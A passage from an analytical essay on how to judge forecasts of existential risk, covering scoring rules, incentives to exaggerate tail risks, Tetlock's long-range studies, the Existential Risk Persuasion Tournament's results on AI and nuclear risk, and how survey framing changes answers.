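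The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. A forecaster whose questions are close to fifty-fifty will score worse than one whose questions are nearly certain, even if both are perfect. These chance differences in the questions far outweigh the small difference between F and G, who disagree on only one question in a hundred.

Most of the luck disappears if F and G answer the same questions. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as the way to compare rival forecasters, averaging each one's scores over the same events and preferring the lower average. F and G then get identical scores on 99% of questions, and their scores can differ only on the remaining 1%.

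Let $\varepsilon$ be G's minimum of 0.01. On a question whose true probability $p$ is below $\varepsilon$, G's Brier score is worse than F's by $(\varepsilon-p)^2$ on average. Over all questions, F's average lead is

$$m=\int_0^{\varepsilon}(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}.$$

The lead on any one question depends on whether the event happens. If it happens, the result is better for G by $2(\varepsilon-p)$ than if it does not. The variance of the lead is therefore approximately

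$$v=\int_0^{\varepsilon}4p(\varepsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\varepsilon^4}{3}.$$

After $N$ questions, F's total lead averages $Nm$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Nv}$. She has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the first is 1.645 times the second, which gives

$$N=\frac{2.71\,v}{m^2}=\frac{8.1}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 81{,}000.$$

The logarithmic score works in the same way. F's average lead is

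$$m=\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left(p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+\varepsilon-p\right)dp=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4},$$

and the variance is

$$v=\int_0^{\varepsilon}p\left(\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\right)^2dp=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

The table compares the two set-ups.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | $\varepsilon^2/4$ | $\varepsilon^3/3$ |
| Variance if they answer different questions | 0.5 | 0.08 |
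| Questions needed from each | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| Variance if they answer the same questions | $\varepsilon^2/4$ | $\varepsilon^4/3$ |
| Questions needed | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| Questions among these with a true probability below 1% | About 1,080 | About 810 |

When F and G answer different questions, the numbers in the table are even larger than those Narayanan and Kapoor give, because they kept only the powers of $\varepsilon$ and dropped the constants. Their arithmetic is sound for the case they describe. But when F and G answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule. That is a thousand times fewer than their figure for the logarithmic score and ten million times fewer than their figure for the Brier score.

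An evaluator doesn't need to ask all 100,000 questions, because the 99% on which F and G agree don't affect the comparison. About 1,000 of the questions on which G's forecast is 1% are enough. Among the 810 in the Brier column, G's forecasts imply that about eight events will happen, but only about four will. Distinguishing four events from eight is an ordinary statistical problem, although the 95% is slightly too high with so few events.

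Statisticians already compare real forecasters in this way. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) compared the Brier scores of FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas betting odds, game by game, over 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019. After about 10,000 games, they could say with 95% confidence that the betting odds had been better on average. Baseball games are not tail events, but the example shows that a small difference in skill can be detected with thousands of shared questions rather than billions.

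### A set of one-in-a-million events

The test is even quicker if all the events are extremely unlikely. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If G's 1% were right, the chance of this would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 5\%.$$

On the betting scale, the result counts against G by a factor of about 20. The factor reaches 100 once about 460 such events have failed to happen. The evaluator can calculate this knowing only that G gave each event 1% and that none happened, without knowing that the true probability is one in a million.

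The events have to be independent. If G assigns a 1% probability to a banking collapse in each of 300 countries, and a single global crisis could cause them all, a year without a collapse is closer to one observation than to 300.

Overstatement also takes much longer to detect when the forecast probability is smaller. Casting the same doubt on a forecast of $p$ takes about $3/p$ questions where the event never happens. That is 30,000 questions for somebody who always says one in 10,000, and 3 million for somebody who always says one in a million. A few hundred such questions can therefore show that 1% is too high, but not whether the right figure is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

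A theorem about forecasts of quantities, such as the number of deaths in the next pandemic, gives the objection more support. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that proper scoring rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences between two forecasts of the most extreme outcomes. For example, mixing a tiny share of a far more alarming forecast into a moderate forecast of pandemic deaths hardly changes the expected score, but that share determines almost all of the probability given to the worst pandemics. No number of questions fixed in advance can therefore rule out every error about the extremes. The theorem does not show that G's habit is undetectable, however, because G's error on each question has a fixed size.

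### The penalty for saying zero

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes people who underestimate tail risks. Anyone who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. The penalty can also be large for forecasts above zero. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it one in a million receives a penalty of 13.8, while one who gave it 1% receives 4.6. The first forecaster gains only about 0.01 on the second each time such an event fails to happen, so she needs more than 900 such non-events to make up the difference.

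This asymmetry remains when we average over both outcomes. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting one in a million when the true probability is 1% adds 0.082 to the average penalty per question, about eight times as much as forecasting 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Under the Brier score, each mistake adds 0.0001.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability should report the high end of her range. More precisely, she should report the average. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million, the average is about 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. They acknowledge in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average, but suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we intuitively mean by her belief.

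The average is still the right number to report. If she faced many separate questions of this kind and her uncertainty was well founded, about 0.34% of the events would happen. If she reported the middle value instead, she would be badly calibrated, because the events would happen 34 times as often as she forecast. A proper scoring rule therefore gives her no reason to exaggerate. But the average depends heavily on how likely she thinks the highest value is, and that is often the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

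### Judging forecasters after a disaster

Outside tournaments, forecasters do face an incentive to exaggerate, because people mostly check forecasts after something has gone wrong. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recall in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

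Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 10,000 observations. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", adds a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over all the observations, the extremist's average squared error is 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the most extreme 5% of observations, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 against 2.12, so anyone who looked only at those cases would pick the wrong forecaster.

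The size of the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a forecaster's credence in a disaster is $q$, and her score matters $w$ times as much to her if the disaster happens. Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, her best report is

$$\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

If $q$ is 1% and $w$ is 100, she should report about 50%. If people will check her forecast only after a disaster, $w$ is effectively infinite and she should always predict a disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that she faces no penalty for a false alarm, because nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens.

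Timing can have a similar effect. A forecast that a war will start before 2030 could come true tomorrow, but it can't be proved false until the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that forecasters who prefer to be rewarded sooner will overstate the chance of such events. They compared the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters on two kinds of question. When the outcome had a fixed date, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time. When the event could happen at any moment before the deadline, the figure was 17.1%. This is also direct evidence that an ordinary track record can expose a habit of overstating risks, at least when the probabilities are moderate.

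For extinction, a formal contest creates the opposite incentive. Forecasters can collect their points only if humanity survives, so $w$ is zero and their best report is zero, whatever they believe. The formula has the same form as the one for the price of a bet on extinction, and it fails for the same reason. A public commentator, however, has a reason to give a high estimate, because an alarming near miss could make her famous. These incentives push estimates in opposite directions, so we can't assume from them alone that published estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

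Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, never by what happened. An evaluator should look at every occasion on which somebody said 10%, including those when the event didn't happen. The test of G's habit follows this advice, since it selects all the questions on which he says 1%, and does so before anyone knows the answers.

### From other rare events to extinction

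Evaluators can therefore detect a habit of overstating tail risks, but only by asking about tail risks other than extinction. Whether the result is relevant to extinction depends on how the forecaster arrived at the number. If G gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction only because he never goes below 1%, then 300 questions about bank failures and dam collapses that didn't happen are a good reason to ignore his number. But a forecaster who gives 10% because of particular arguments about AI may be perfectly calibrated on dams and still wrong about AI, or poorly calibrated on dams and right about AI.

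*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests watching for earlier events that bear on the risk. In its example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would move from 10% to 10.2%.

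These extra numbers make it possible to find a mistake before any catastrophe. The first person's figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance that it leads to catastrophe alone give a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. The second person's figures are consistent, but seeing whether the attack happens would hardly test them. If it didn't happen, he would only have to lower his estimate to 9.2%.

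The same essay proposes tracking who is right about AI in the short run, and trusting people less if the pace of progress keeps surprising them. A record of correct forecasts about new AI models supports a person's judgement on the first step of Ord's estimate for AI, whether people will build agents that outperform humans at almost every task. To apply that record to the second step, whether such agents would cause a catastrophe, we need a reason to think that people who are good at predicting AI capabilities are also good at predicting whether humanity will keep control of AI systems.

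## Does skill at short-range forecasting carry over to existential risk?

Much of the evidence on whether skill at one kind of forecast carries over to another comes from Philip Tetlock, who has tested forecasters since the 1980s. In his first large project, specialists in world politics forecast events one to five years ahead. They struggled to beat both well-educated people from other fields and simple rules that assumed events would keep happening at their past rate. Their accuracy also fell as they forecast further ahead. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that these results had no direct bearing on forecasts beyond five years, and so did not show that such forecasts are futile.

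Tetlock's team then took part in tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. Typical questions were about Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis or casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea. Some participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were unusually accurate again and again. Longterm Wiki lists four methods that beat the crowd's average forecast: picking out superforecasters, training people, putting them in teams, and giving some forecasts more weight than others. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by 8% to 12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25% to 40%.

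Those gains come from short-range questions, usually up to about two years ahead. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% in the tournaments. The best method of combining forecasts from Tetlock's team did beat the analysts, but partly because the analysts' forecasts were combined less effectively. Few studies compare skilled generalists with experts, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

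### Forecasts over 25 years

Forecasts of ten years or more take at least ten years to score, so most arguments about their accuracy rely on a few old forecasts that look brilliant or foolish in hindsight, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Tetlock's study is one of the few exceptions. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers.

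The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last two columns give the scores of two simple rules. One always forecasts no change, and the other always forecasts the rate at which changes happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Specialists | Other forecasters | "No change" | True average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
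| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, also calculated how often a forecaster would give a higher probability to a case where the change happened than to one where it did not. For nuclear specialists, this was 98% at 5 years and 97% at 25, while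 for the others it fell from 93% to 89%. For border changes, it fell from 86% to 75%, and specialists had no advantage.

The likely reason is that countries acquire nuclear weapons in much the same way, while borders change for many different reasons. To acquire the weapons, a country needs the technology, a motive, and leaders who will put up with sanctions. Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023) that nuclear proliferation is so technical that someone who only follows the news will almost certainly miss something important. Existential risk from AI is also technical, but no such catastrophe has ever happened, so specialists can't have learned the usual path to one.

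The study is too small to prove much. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

For existential risk, the answer scale is an even bigger problem. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to enter zero for any probability closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. MacAskill's 1% for existential risk and Fodor's 0.05% for AI would both have been recorded as zero. The study therefore shows that some people can tell likely changes from unlikely ones decades ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.05% risk.

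In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, and the others at 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so the specialists' better record does not help us choose a figure for the century. A nuclear war by 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists the worse average Brier score (0.85 against 0.73).

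### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because they depend on quick feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, tried to adapt them by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general.

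The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team saw the forecasts and arguments of another team and could revise its own. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

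In the XPT, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of all humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table shows median estimates for the period to 2100. The experts in the last two rows are specialists in the hazard named in each row.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
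|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters also gave median probabilities of catastrophe of 1% from a natural pathogen, 0.8% from an engineered pathogen, and 0.05% from other natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes. They put extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and extinction from natural hazards at roughly a tenth of the nuclear figure or less. Their extinction estimates for single hazards add up to less than half of their 1% estimate for all causes. Medians need not add up, and the total also covers dangers nobody has thought of, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake.

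The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the gap on nuclear weapons was nearly as large as the gap on AI: the experts' figure for extinction was about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and about eight times for AI. Most people who gave a high estimate for one hazard also gave high estimates for the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile humanity is rather than about AI in particular.

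None of these figures is an estimate of existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people and could lose its potential without dying out. The superforecasters could therefore put extinction at 1% and still think existential catastrophe more likely than that, though probably not as likely as Ord's one in six. They also rank the hazards differently from Ord. He thinks engineered pandemics are over 30 times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

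The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant said that everything took longer than expected and that most of the other participants' notes seemed hastily written.

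### Predicting other people's predictions

The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea. If you and I each expect the other to aim for the truth, the truth is the natural answer for us to coordinate on. I can then do best by working out the most accurate answer and assuming that you will reach it too.

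In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that people put as much effort into predicting each other as into predicting events.

It does not show that reciprocal scoring finds the truth when all the forecasters are missing the same thing. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction from AI, but expects the others to say 1%, must predict 1% to earn the reward, however good her reasons for 20% are. The method works only if forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy and the evidence they share points in the right direction. On an ordinary political question, they can expect the news to move everyone towards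 the right answer, but there is much less evidence to do that for extinction.

XPT participants gave their own probabilities separately from their predictions of other people's estimates, so those who disagreed with the group could still say what they believed. Participants who were best at predicting others' estimates gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put extinction from AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

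These people may not be the most reliable, because their success at predicting others' estimates has another possible explanation. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate will tend to guess too high for everyone else. She would be a poor judge of her colleagues' views, but that would not make her wrong about AI. This does not explain everything, however, because it should favour people close to the median, and the best predictors were well below it.

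Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a similar pattern among the participants most worried about AI. These participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others in the study were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. They suggest this may partly explain why months of discussion changed so few minds.

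That is plausible, but the same pattern could come from a consistent view of AI. Someone who expects the danger to begin only when AI systems can outperform people at almost everything has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years, but her long-range forecasts will look extreme. Her tendency to overestimate other people's worry is harder to explain this way, though it may only reflect the people she talks to. The explanation based on embarrassment also applies just as well to people with very low estimates, whose forecasts won't be tested soon either.

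### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

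Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result reflects poorly on the forecasters, but neither rule is suitable for predicting extinction. A rule that predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero every year, including the year it happened, and its earlier correct predictions would give no warning.

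The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. A median works because some people guess too high and others too low, so it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

The questions about AI show such a mistake. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

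| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On the betting scale from the previous section, each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of 2 to 4. The results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Their combined weight is therefore much closer to that of a single result than to the factor of about 65 that four independent results would give.

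For climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was \$4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was \$3.50, but the actual cost was \$7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

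### Accurate forecasters disagreed about the risk

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants didn't lean toward either high or low estimates, so their accuracy gives us no reason to favor one over the other.

Accuracy on the XPT's 38 questions is almost no help in choosing between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions, and the more accurate forecasters in the tournament did not give lower estimates. People often prefer the 1% because superforecasters have proven records, but the XPT gives little support for that preference, and no more for preferring the 6%.

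The result is also too weak to show that skill at forecasting is irrelevant to existential risk. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, and this hides any real relationship. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill and the rest from luck, and that the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation we should expect to observe is then

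$$0.3\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.15.$$

With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of about 0.15 roughly half the time, and more often once people drop out. The quarter is an assumption, but with any similar figure the XPT can rule out only a strong relationship, and a moderate one could exist in either direction.

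An overall score can also hide relationships that cancel out. Someone who expects technology to change quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on hydrogen. The AI questions are more relevant to existential risk from AI, but there are few of them and their results are closely linked.

Most importantly, hardly any of the 38 questions resembled a catastrophe. Knowing how fast test scores have been rising helps to forecast the next one, but forecasting extinction from AI requires judging whether a system not yet built would escape human control and whether people could stop it. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about AI in the near future than about its risks. When people with very different estimates of the risk make similar short-range forecasts, the results of those forecasts are little help in telling whose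 estimate is right.

### What the 2030 questions can add

In 2030, the next large group of XPT questions will have answers, covering AI, the economy, global temperature, clean energy, disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons. The answers will show whether the people who were most accurate after three years still are after eight, and whether they see more or less long-term risk than the other forecasters. If skill lasts that long, we will have more reason to trust skilled forecasters about the next decade of AI progress, which is one part of any estimate for the century.

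One question is whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 9. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.09, because both groups thought he probably would not.

We will learn even less from the forecasts of catastrophe itself. Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and AI experts gave it 0.35%. If none happens by then, the odds favouring the superforecasters over the experts will rise by about a third of one percent.

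For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found should, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

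## How much do the answers depend on how the question is put?

XPT participants changed their forecasts only a little over months of argument. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. When the institute asked members of the public the same question in two ways, the answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

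### The same people, asked twice

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The institute then asked the same group again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities, such as getting tails with a fair coin (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People now answered in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while 1 in 15 million means about 530.

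The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the answers. The scale could have lowered them through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or has in mind. In one experiment that titotal describes, people guessed that more African countries belonged to the United Nations after they saw a roulette wheel stop at a high number. Everyday percentages are nearly always between 1 and 100, while people hear "one in a million" mostly about lotteries, so each scale may pull answers towards its familiar range.

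More direct evidence that the examples mattered came later, when Karger's team removed the least likely ones from the list and several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They may have had no idea how small the risk was, or they may have wanted to say it was as small as possible. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

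Examples can also inform people. Karger thinks many people don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. During the interview he asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning deaths, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger does not yet know whether examples help on average.

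The public's second answer is not necessarily the right one. At a constant rate, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas hominin species have typically lasted less than a million years. As titotal points out, at least one of the two answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and both could be.

### Specialists also disagree enormously

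The XPT's participants all answered on the same scale, but their answers still varied enormously. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

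One reason is that probabilities have no natural lower limit other than zero. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is above 10,000 and below a few billion, so the guess can't be off by more than a factor of about 100,000. Nothing similar limits how far off a guess at the probability of extinction can be.

The experts disagreed more about the next few years than about the century, and the reason is less clear. If they disagreed only about the size of a constant yearly risk, the ratio between a high and a low estimate would be about the same for any short period. Some may expect the danger to begin only after 2030, which would be a real disagreement about AI. But near-term risks are also smaller, and people may be bad at telling tiny probabilities apart.

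A group's median can hide all this. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median for total extinction was narrow, with an upper limit only about twice the lower one. Another reader explained that the interval describes the median, not any forecaster's own uncertainty. Many forecasters round to the same few numbers, which keeps the median steady even when some forecasts are very far apart.

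### Why small probabilities go wrong

Rounding can distort the answers. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1%. If she rejects 0% because extinction is possible, she overstates her belief a hundredfold. The public's median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030 and 1% by 2050, which, taken literally, implies no risk between 2030 and 2050.

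Surveying people about extinction can also raise the probability they give it, because the survey makes them think about it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them.

Many people also have little sense of what counts as a small probability. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. A 15% chance of extinction from most other dangers would horrify an optimist.

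titotal suggests that modesty makes this worse. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. titotal found the same reasoning in an essay on asteroids, whose author thought it overconfident to put the chance that somebody would deliberately steer one into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. Yet very few people want to kill billions, and those who do would need a great deal of money, many accomplices and excellent aim.

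People do better with dangers that kill somebody every year. Since 1978, psychologists have asked people how many deaths each of up to 41 causes accounts for per year, and compared the answers with the true numbers, which span five orders of magnitude. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) uses eleven sets of these judgements to test how much noise a method of measuring beliefs can tolerate. It finds that even very noisy reports reveal a belief's rough location, but not its finer detail. However, people hear about car crashes and heart attacks all their lives, and they have no such experience of extinction.

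Answers also depend on how a question divides up the future. Suppose a survey lists ten routes to extinction and a respondent gives each 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero. Her total is about 10%, and adding more routes would raise it. Splitting one route into a chain of steps can lower the estimate, as it did in Silver's forecast about Trump. The XPT shows no clear sign that listing hazards inflated the total, since the superforecasters' median estimates for single hazards added up to less than their median for all causes.

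Respondents may also picture a different event from the one in the question. The XPT's threshold for extinction is the death of more than 99.9999% of humanity. A commenter on Morris's post suspects that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, and even the higher figure would leave about 800,000 people alive.

### Who answers: an evening at Harvard

Survey results also depend on who takes part. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 attendees who completed surveys both before and after the talk.

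Before the talk, the audience was asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was already in the 40–60% band. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered almost the same question without that assumption, and their median was 5%. The assumption may explain part of the gap, as may the answer bands and more than two years of progress in AI. Self-selection may also have contributed, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. They were not a sample of Harvard either, as half of the 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates.

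The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% band, which exaggerates the change because the middle bands were 20 points wide. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
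|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People also became more confident in their answers, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive speaker, who was one of the two researchers, could equally explain it. They acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers, and they did not ask the audience again weeks later.

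Still, people can reasonably change an estimate after hearing an argument, and it makes sense that newcomers changed theirs most. The public survey is more troubling because its examples of coins, lightning and presidents gave people no new information about nuclear war, disease or AI.

### Does practice protect forecasters?

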